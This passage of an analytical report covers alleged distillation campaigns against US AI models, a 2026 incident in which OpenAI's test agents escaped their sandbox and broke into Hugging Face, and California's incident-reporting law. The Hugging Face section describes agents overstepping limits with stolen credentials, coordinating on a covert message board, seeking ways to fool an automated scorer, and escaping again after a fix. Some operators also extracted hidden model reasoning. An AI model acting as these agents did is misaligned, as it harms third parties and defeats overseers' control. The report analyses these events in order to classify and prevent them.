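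A company can easily test itself against a fixed description like this by hiring ten professionals and seeing how far they get. But the description may become out of date. AI agents already let attackers search for weaknesses faster and more cheaply, so ten people with €1 million can attempt more in 2026 than they could when RAND published its scale. A company that only just stopped such a team in 2024 may not stop one now with the same defences.

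The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains no dangerous ability from stealing a model worse than one that is already free. This fits the Code's purpose of limiting risks to society, but the theft could still harm the company, if its business depends on the model, or people whose personal data the model has memorised.

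Applying the exemption requires judging what "less capable" means. Suppose a closed model is worse than a free one at mathematics and programming but better at planning laboratory work with viruses. It may rank lower on an average of the three, yet a thief would gain the ability that the Code is meant to keep from spreading. It seems safer to exempt a model only if a free one matches it in every dangerous ability. A model can also become exempt without being changed. If a developer releases a model in January and somebody publishes the weights of a better one in October, the commitment covers the first model for only nine months.

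## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns

A competitor who cannot access a model's weights can still query the model and train another one on its answers, a technique called distillation. US developers routinely distill their own models, but in 2026 they accused Chinese companies of distilling those models without permission, on a huge scale and through false accounts.

### Teacher and student

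In distillation, a model called the student learns from the answers of another model, called the teacher. Suppose the teacher is given the text "The patient has a fever and a stiff neck, so the doctor suspects" and assigns "meningitis" a probability of 80 percent, "influenza" 15 percent, and other words the rest. These probabilities show the student which words are plausible and how plausible each one is, while a sentence in a textbook would show it only one of those words.

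Training adjusts the student to minimize −Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the teacher's probability for word *i* and *qᵢ* is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two lists of probabilities match. The teacher's owner can read its whole list, but a customer usually sees only the word drawn from it. Drawn words are enough in principle, because the average of −log *q* over many of them approaches the same sum, but this takes more answers. Estimating the 15 percent to within about 2 points would take about 320 draws from this one sentence, though in practice a student learns from many different sentences at once.

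Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* traces the technique to work by Rich Caruana's team in 2006 and gives DistilBERT, from 2019, as an early success. DistilBERT was 40 percent smaller and 60 percent faster than the model it was distilled from, Google's language model BERT, but kept 97 percent of BERT's performance. Developers still distil their large models to offer customers something cheaper. In October 2024, OpenAI encouraged its customers to distil its best models and told them how, although its terms forbade using the answers to build a competing model.

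### The campaigns that US developers allege

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese companies of getting access anyway, through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and an answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or 1 percent.

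Most of the requests would have looked innocent on their own. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and data attached to the requests, which in DeepSeek's case led to specific researchers. Some other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also noticed that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, though this is weaker evidence because ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly.

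In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused the technology company Alibaba of copying Claude's capabilities through 28.8 million exchanges on 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives a much higher figure for Alibaba and includes figures for four other companies.

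| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

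The averages are calculated as if the traffic lasted for the whole period. If both of Anthropic's figures for Alibaba are complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the 56 days after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but the campaign would have had to run at about three quarters of its peak for eight weeks after Anthropic reported it to the Senate. Anthropic may instead have found earlier traffic that it missed in June.

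The companies also did not necessarily use every exchange as a training example. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used Claude mostly to clean up data it had already collected, while Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. The forwarding harmed people outside the dispute, because the requests contained passwords, internal documents and personal details that the customers thought they were giving to a different company.

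OpenAI reported a smaller campaign on September 30 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators tried to extract "protected reasoning", the notes a model makes while it works through a problem, which OpenAI hides from users. They got the models to reproduce the notes, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity began on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25 with 16,000 requests from 4,000 users. That is an average of only four requests per user, so a limit on requests per account would not have stopped it. OpenAI said it had ended the campaign by July 28 and had since fixed the bug.

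OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence, citing security reasons. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI called the attempts "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. Moonshot had denied in July making its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

### The advisory of September 8

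The US government had already sided with the developers in April, when the head of the White House science office, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of copying American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

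The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies wanted to copy the models' reasoning, programming, mathematics and agentic skills (carrying out tasks with software tools), as well as their abilities in legal work, creative writing and customer service dialogue.

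The advisory names the models each company used, but the entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot do not explain how the agencies know this, and some details are odd. The agencies say DeepSeek took data from 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. At least eight of those came out after R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. Two, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after that period ended. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets people build on it. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

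The agencies also conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, not a supplement to it. Scale alone cannot establish that, because ten billion tokens from US models would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. But developers use far less data in the last stages of training, where a model learns to reason and follow instructions, and good examples matter much more there.

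It is unclear how far the advisory independently confirms Anthropic's account, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. But the agencies also name StepFun, which Anthropic's reports do not, so they had at least one other source.

They advise developers to watch for unusual usage, share information with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The last measure can harm honest customers. If a detector wrongly flags one ordinary request in 10,000, a service that handles a billion ordinary requests will deliberately give worse answers to 100,000 of them. The affected customers would see the same silent degradation that bugs in Claude caused in 2025, and would find it just as hard to prove.

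### How a distilled copy differs from the weights

A model run from stolen weights gives the same answers as the original on every subject. Distillation instead makes a different model more like the original at the tasks in the training data. It requires a model to start from, chips to train it on and people who know how to train it.

A model trained on another model's answers can become much more like it. In January 2025, DeepSeek published an experiment with its own model R1, whose full reasoning it could read. It collected about 800,000 examples, mostly of R1's reasoning, and used them to train smaller models. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a US mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. A model of the same size that had learned by trial and error instead of from R1 solved 47 percent.

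The alleged campaigns were large enough to produce an effect like this. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in ten days in the part of Zhipu's operation that processed Claude's reasoning. But DeepSeek had selected its examples carefully, and outsiders can't normally see how Claude or GPT reasons, because the developers now hide or summarise it. Without the reasoning, a student model is trained on the teacher's answer to a hard problem but not on the steps that led to it.

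This protection has failed before. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, published in August 2026, describes how independent researchers got weaker models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reveal the hidden reasoning of stronger ones. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers could no longer do this after reporting it to the companies.

A distilled model, like a stolen one, runs without the protections on the developer's servers, though it may learn to refuse some requests if its training data contain refusals. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation helped a student model reach dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges had little to do with either, but it has not published the figures. The claim is plausible, since a model that reasons better in general will probably reason better about viruses too. However, Anthropic has an interest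 in the claim because it uses the campaigns to argue for stricter controls on chip exports.

### Whether it is theft

Google calls the practice intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Computer Weekly quotes OpenAI's milder complaint to US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on what OpenAI and others had developed. The developers argue that most of a model's value lies in its abilities, that they spent enormous sums developing those abilities, and that a competitor who copies them through fraud has taken that value whether or not it took any files.

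China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' advisory the day after its publication. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. It promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In a fuller translation in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry also complains that US companies have themselves distilled Chinese models extensively and put unfair geographic restrictions in their user agreements.

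The ministry is right that distillation is a legitimate technique, and the three US agencies also call it legitimate and useful. Its charge of double standards is weaker, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows anyone to distil it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors from distilling their models. The ministry mostly argues that distillation is acceptable, and offers much less in response to the thousands of accounts in false names.

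Another objection, from outside China, is that the developers did something similar themselves. The Decoder finds it ironic that Google and OpenAI should complain about data theft, since they and Anthropic trained their models on books, articles and code without permission. That makes it difficult for the developers to argue that learning from someone else's published work is theft in itself, though it doesn't excuse fraud. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that building a library out of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. If the same distinction between training and how the material was obtained applies here, the Chinese companies might reasonably defend training on the models' answers, but would have a poor defence for the fraudulent accounts they used to collect them.

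This report defines theft as taking or copying a model, its data or the secrets behind it, and ordinary answers are none of these. Claude gave the companies answers on request, as it does for any customer. The companies broke Anthropic's terms of use by asking under false names and using the answers to train their own models. Similarly, a chef who is banned from a rival's restaurant, eats there in disguise and works out the recipes has deceived the owner, but most people would not say he stole the recipes.

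Two other parts of the campaigns are closer to theft. Some resellers paid with stolen cards or used other companies' access keys, which is theft, but its first victims are the owners of the cards and keys. The operators also extracted hidden reasoning that the developers had deliberately withheld, which is much like taking a secret. An assessor could reasonably record that extraction as theft and the rest as unauthorised distillation.

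How a company classifies distillation affects how it responds. A company that treats it entirely as theft may spend its money on guarding the weights, which does nothing to stop a competitor from copying the model's answers as a customer. "Malicious attack" is not obviously a better label. Breaking the terms of use is unauthorised in a sense, but that description also covers minor violations, such as a student sharing a password with a flatmate.

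### What US law forbids

Using stolen cards or keys is illegal in the United States, whatever the thief does with the answers. If a user breaks the terms of use, the developer can sue for breach of contract, though it may struggle to collect from a company in China. Breaking the terms is probably not a crime in itself. The main federal law against hacking forbids accessing a computer without authorisation, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, in a case about a police officer who had misused a database he was allowed to search.

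Copyright gives the developers little protection, because US law covers only works with a human author and the developers' terms generally give customers the rights to the answers.

Trade secret law is more promising but ambiguous. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, it is improper to acquire a secret by misrepresentation, but proper to acquire it by reverse engineering, which means examining a product to work out how it functions. Distillation through a false account looks like both. In 2020, a federal appeals court considered a comparable case in which a competitor had used a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that this could be misappropriation of the database behind the site, even though anyone was free to look up a single quote. Developers could argue that their models' answers are like those quotes. But the decision does not bind the federal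 courts in California, and a model's abilities are harder to identify as a secret than the contents of a database.

Export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that they do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The government could put the companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the government had neither done so nor issued a comprehensive new policy on distillation.

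Several proposals are before Congress. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports both a listing and a House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, arguing that they would give US developers more time to make their models safe. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, describes a less forceful bill from October that would have NIST help companies counter the campaigns. The measures closest to passing concern hardware. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package. These bills could slow distillation indirectly, because a company needs chips to train a student model.

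### The size of the loss

The answers were cheap. If an average answer had 1,000 tokens and a million tokens cost $25, the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have cost about $3.8 million. Anthropic earned money from any accounts that paid with valid cards.

Developers worry about losing business to a cheaper competitor. Suppose Alibaba's Qwen models took $100 million of sales from Anthropic in a year. Estimating how much of that was due to distillation would require knowing how good Qwen would have been without Claude's answers. Alibaba could find out by training the same model with and without them, but outsiders cannot. Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency clearly did not come from engineering alone. That may well be true, but it does not show whether the answers saved a company two weeks or a year.

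DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $5.6 million for V3. The NSA, CISA and FBI call this figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. But the technical report that gave the figure also said it covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was not an estimate of what the model cost to develop.

The number of exchanges is a poor substitute for a dollar figure. It includes requests that Claude refused, and may include answers that a developer had deliberately made less useful. It leaves out traffic the developer failed to recognise and transcripts that companies bought from third parties, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. A thousand well-chosen examples of reasoning can also improve a student model more than a million routine ones.

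## One event under four labels: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and copied private data. Nobody seems to have intended the break-in, whereas the companies accused of copying Claude's answers meant to copy them. The event could arguably be called a failure, an accident, an attack or a theft, and the choice affected how people responded.

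### Two companies discover the same event

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. The company had found an intrusion that an AI agent system had carried out from start to finish, but it did not know whose system it was. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, and it published a technical report on August 26.

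On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their own findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI's offices and reviewed about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they report that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

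The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block such work for customers, to measure the models' full ability. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out.

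| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
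| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its data is affected |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents breaking into more of its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
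| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI therefore took nine days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and for part of that time it was asking Hugging Face about its own data. It realised this when staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

The signs before July 8 matter more, because OpenAI could still have prevented the break-in then. In June, on-call staff knew that agents in the test were using an internal service to exchange messages and get around the network, but advised that there was no need to stop. In July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI says in its technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand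 what the agents' communication meant.

In effect, OpenAI treated the July episode as a software flaw. That was correct but incomplete, and the repair was a reasonable response. But when the same kind of agents took the same kind of test again, they found another way out less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says that its current monitoring, which covers the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is easier to build a monitor that detects a known event than a future one.

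### What the agents reached

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The summary gives a count of about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and 13. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed.

The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test. The only customer records they read were technical data about searches. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models, datasets and applications it offers to the public, and checked that its published software was clean.

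OpenAI's longer list includes commands that the agents ran on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, passwords and keys for several internal systems, and four private code repositories that they downloaded. This is compatible with Hugging Face's figure of five datasets, which covers only customers' content. The agents also used four accounts on four other online services, two of them only to read. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

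Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would check how they had got their answers. Hugging Face concluded that they had come to steal the test's solutions, but the agents had worked out within hours how to compute the answers the test asked for. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted clues about the scorer and about 30 wanted solutions or other agents' records. These proportions are rough because an AI model classified the motives and the researchers had no time to check its work closely.

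The scorer did not check for this. The agents could have submitted the computed answers and received full marks, so they did not need to break in, even to cheat.

### Failure, accident, attack and theft

*System failure* is the easiest category to apply, because the test environment was supposed to contain the agents and did not. Avižienis and colleagues would trace this failure to several faults, including an unknown flaw in another company's software and the decision in June to let the test continue.

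The test was also flawed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's trials, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had nothing useful to do except look for another way to pass.

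The label "failure" fits this event less naturally. The models did not do the task as instructed, but they were also very good at something nobody wanted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) calls these two kinds of problem incompetence and competence. The distinction matters for prevention because making a model more capable usually helps with incompetence but could have made this event worse.

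The event was an *accident* if nobody intended it and it caused a loss. OpenAI calls the agents' actions unintended, and there is no public evidence to the contrary. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists, and some of its customers lost the privacy of their data. These losses are real, though modest compared with an injury. The agents had certainly planned to get in, so whether "nobody" intended the event depends on whether they count as somebody.

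The label *malicious attack* is also hard to apply. The access was unauthorised, but an attack must also be deliberate, and the only deliberation about Hugging Face was in the agents' reasoning. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls the event an "accidental cyberattack", which is a fair description but does not settle whether to list it as an accident or an attack.

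*Theft*, in the sense of copying data without authorisation, does not depend on motive. The agents copied a private 731-megabyte file of test material from a user's account, and a copy ended up on OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI thus acquired another party's data without wanting it, which is the reverse of Linwei Ding's case. Some private data also ended up in public datasets on Hugging Face, in at least one case in encrypted form. The owners may lose something even if nobody misuses the copies, because once the answers to a test circulate, a high score may show only that a model has seen them.

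The labels "failure" and "theft" therefore apply whether or not an AI system can have intentions, but the choice between "accident" and "attack" depends on whether an AI system can be an attacker.

### What people did under each label

Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker" and reported the incident to law enforcement. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says the company went to the local police, while The Decoder says it contacted the FBI. Both may be right, as the company mentioned "agencies" in the plural.

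Hugging Face suspected that somebody was running either a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an open model without any. It did not mention that a developer might have lost control of its own test. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the day before OpenAI came forward, likewise discussed the event alongside state hackers and cybercriminals. The article also noted that the US government was considering a ban on open-source models. If the intrusion had remained unsolved, supporters of a ban could easily have cited it as evidence, although the models responsible were closed.

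The company closed the weaknesses that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened its alerts. These fixes did not depend on the guess, because they would help against a criminal, a spy or another runaway test.

OpenAI changed its label over the summer. In July it described an "unprecedented cyber incident" and focused on containment. It hired CrowdStrike to check its findings, told the vendor about the software flaws its models had found, and on July 25 stopped all training and use of the research model. In August it described "misaligned behavior", meaning that the models had pursued something their developer did not want, and it widened its plans to include training.

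The engineering review had found a cause in training. Models had sometimes been rewarded for answers they got by exploiting their surroundings, and they did this more often as training went on. OpenAI now plans to train its models more on the dangers of unauthorised access and to look for misbehaviour throughout training. It has published no results that show whether this works. A review limited to network security would probably have missed the training problem, because firewall settings don't show what a model learned months earlier.

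OpenAI also found fault with its own categories, writing that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories" and that responding to it can take specialists from several teams. It is therefore adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour that specifies which teams must respond and who may stop a test. The signs in June and July show why it needs one. Staff saw a security alert and a broken service, and both times somebody dealt with the immediate problem, but nobody with the authority to stop the research model was responsible for asking why the agents kept behaving this way.

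Other labels concerned OpenAI's duties. Booth describes a loss of control. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, called the event a "crime" and complained that the company had been free to keep it secret.

### Whether an AI system can be an attacker

One view is that events should be classified by human intent, which would make this one an accident. On this view, only people can carry out attacks, and the agents were dangerous equipment that got loose, like a runaway lorry that hits a house. Avižienis and colleagues define malicious faults by the aims of the people behind them, and the people at OpenAI wanted a test score.

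Some of the agents' behaviour supports this. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's timeline, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune reports that whenever the agent sent the cloud provider a potentially destructive command, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

Sorting by human intent also keeps attention on the people who could have prevented the event. If the agents were classed as the attackers, OpenAI might present itself as one of their victims. In a sense it was, since the agents broke into its systems too.

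The intrusion still counts as an accident on OpenAI's part because the intended targets were test programs, even though OpenAI had told the models to exploit software and had removed the filters that might have stopped them. Similarly, if an army's shell lands in a village during an exercise, the deaths are an accident even though the gunners meant to fire.

Schneier asks how the intrusion differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988, and why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the main federal law against hacking. Robert Morris, the student who wrote the worm, did not intend the damage, but a court convicted him because he had intended to get into other people's computers. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended to do that. His conviction shows that an unintended disaster can be a crime, but not that this intrusion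 was one.

The argument from intent is less useful for practical questions. Hugging Face's records would have looked much the same if a criminal had ordered the break-in. A victim who must know what strangers intended before classifying an event can't classify it in the first hours, when it matters most. Schneier also predicts that the same break-in by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. He is probably right, even if nobody at that company had intended it either.

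Methods used against accidents also assume that the hazard will not look for a way round them. A guard rail on a bend works because drivers are not looking for a gap in it. But the agents found another way out after OpenAI's repair of July 6 blocked the first.

The rival argument is that the event was an attack because of what the agents did. They used other people's credentials, extended their access step by step, and proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-looking description. OpenAI itself calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization".

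The runaway lorry is also a poor comparison because the agents' reasoning shows that some could tell what was off limits. One of them wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from an account they had broken into, and dropped the idea when a third objected that this would be social engineering, or tricking a person into giving access. A few agents held back, but more than 90 percent of the 533 active on the message board during the main attack joined in.

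A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what drives its behaviour. But this argument relies only on the fact that the agents distinguished permitted actions from forbidden ones, planned to take forbidden ones, and carried out those plans.

Conduct alone can mislead, however, as Hugging Face found during its investigation. It tried to analyse the agents' commands with commercial AI models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they looked like hacking. The company had to use an open Chinese model on its own machines instead. An investigator has permission and an intruder does not, so telling them apart requires knowing who gave it.

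Both arguments are partly right because "attacker" has two meanings. In a threat model, it refers to whatever might look for a weakness and adapt when blocked. The agents fit that description, and it would be a mistake to leave them out because they have no malice. Chin allows for this by treating intent separately from whether the actor is human or AI. He argues that a sufficiently competent AI system can cause a sudden loss of control without intending to. He also avoids the term "threat modelling" for such risks because it implies that somebody is making a threat.

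In court, an attacker is someone to hold responsible. The agents cannot fill that role because they cannot pay damages and prison would not deter them. A September lawsuit avoids this problem by claiming that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

California later sued OpenAI as well. The state accuses the company of ignoring warning signs and knowingly testing risky models in an unsafe environment, according to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a summary of NBC News reporting in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. This accusation of carelessness could succeed even if the event was an accident. A company can therefore design its defences as if its agents were possible attackers and still be held responsible for what they do when those defences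 fail.

### Google DeepMind's alternative

Google DeepMind had already proposed a scheme that covers such an event. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It divides the risks into four areas according to what would reduce them.

| Area | What happens | Main driver | Fit with the Hugging Face case |
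|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI to cause harm | The user is an adversary | Poor: OpenAI's staff asked for exploits of test programs only |
| Misalignment | The AI does something it knows its developer did not intend | The AI is an adversary | Good |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without realising it | The world is complex | Poor: agents wrote that the target was out of bounds |
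| Structural risks | Many agents interact and no single one is at fault | Incentives, culture and the like | Partial |

Classification under the scheme depends on what the AI knew, whereas the argument from human intent depends only on what people wanted. The scheme therefore separates two kinds of event that could both be called accidents. If an agent had deleted a customer's dataset because it misread a file name, that would be a mistake, and better information might have prevented it. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion already had the relevant information. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the task's scope, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

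The evidence of what the agents knew is good but incomplete. Roughly 700 agents took part, and Wijk and colleagues searched between 10 and 30 records for this evidence. They found that agents often recognised the activity as unintended, and they found no case in which an agent decided it was part of the task. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the material. They saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

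Outsiders also cannot easily judge how clear the agents' instructions were. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions allowed only one specified weakness for each task. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report does not include the prompt. The agents also received assignments from each other, and OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings. An agent may have given another agent's request some of the authority of a user's.

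The case also partly fits the structural category because of that cooperation. About 1,200 agents used the message board. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from an experiment, and the group managed things that its members probably could not have done alone. But individual agents were also at fault, since each one that joined did something it had no permission to do. Correcting individual agents' behaviour would have helped, and so would stopping them from communicating.

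For an organisation that develops AI, this scheme describes the event better than the choice between accident and attack, but it is less useful to a victim. On July 16, Hugging Face could not have told misuse from misalignment, because only OpenAI could read the instructions and reasoning that distinguished them. The scheme also sorts risks by source and has no category for what was lost, so an assessor would have to record the copied datasets separately.

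### How often such events happen

One intrusion is not enough to estimate how often such intrusions happen, and the share of agents involved is a poor guide too. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If the total was 30,000, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face were about 2.3 percent. But their decisions were not independent, because most joined after reading about the attack on the message board. Without the board, there might have been a handful of attempts or none. The intrusion could equally be counted as one event in one large test.

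An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Booth also reports that in April Anthropic disclosed unauthorised access by its Mythos model, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the July event was part of a wider pattern.

The only total comes from California's complaint. According to SGGP, it alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times and had made 27 of the cases public. If that is correct, a count of public cases would include only about a third of the company's total. The total is little help in judging how often agents get out of control without the number of tests, or how dangerous the cases were without a definition of an incident, since an agent that opens a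 forbidden web page and one that takes over a server might each count once.

The conditions also differed from ordinary use, since the agents had impossible tasks, very large budgets and no filters. In follow-up tests, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. That is reassuring about a single session, but a large service could still have many cases. If agents in a test did this once in 100 runs and customers' agents once in 10,000, a service with a million comparable runs a day would have about 100 cases daily. Neither rate is known, and most customers do not ask for anything like a working exploit.

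## Which events the law counts: California and the European Union

A developer that loses control of agents in a test has to tell the authorities only if the law counts the event as an incident. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both California and the European Union had reporting rules for developers of the most advanced models. The European rules cover far more events than the Californian ones.

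### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds:

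| Incident | Harm required | Closest categories |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without authorisation | At least one death or bodily injury | Theft, malicious attack |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Malicious attack, accident |
| A developer loses control of a model | At least one death or bodily injury | System failure, accident |
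| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk | System failure, near miss |

A catastrophic risk must arise from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The deaths, injuries or losses must come from a single incident.

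Short summaries of these rules can mislead. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as "fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damages", which leaves out serious injuries. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would still meet the law's definition. The threshold also doesn't apply if a developer loses control of a model or somebody takes its weights, and in those cases one injured person is enough.

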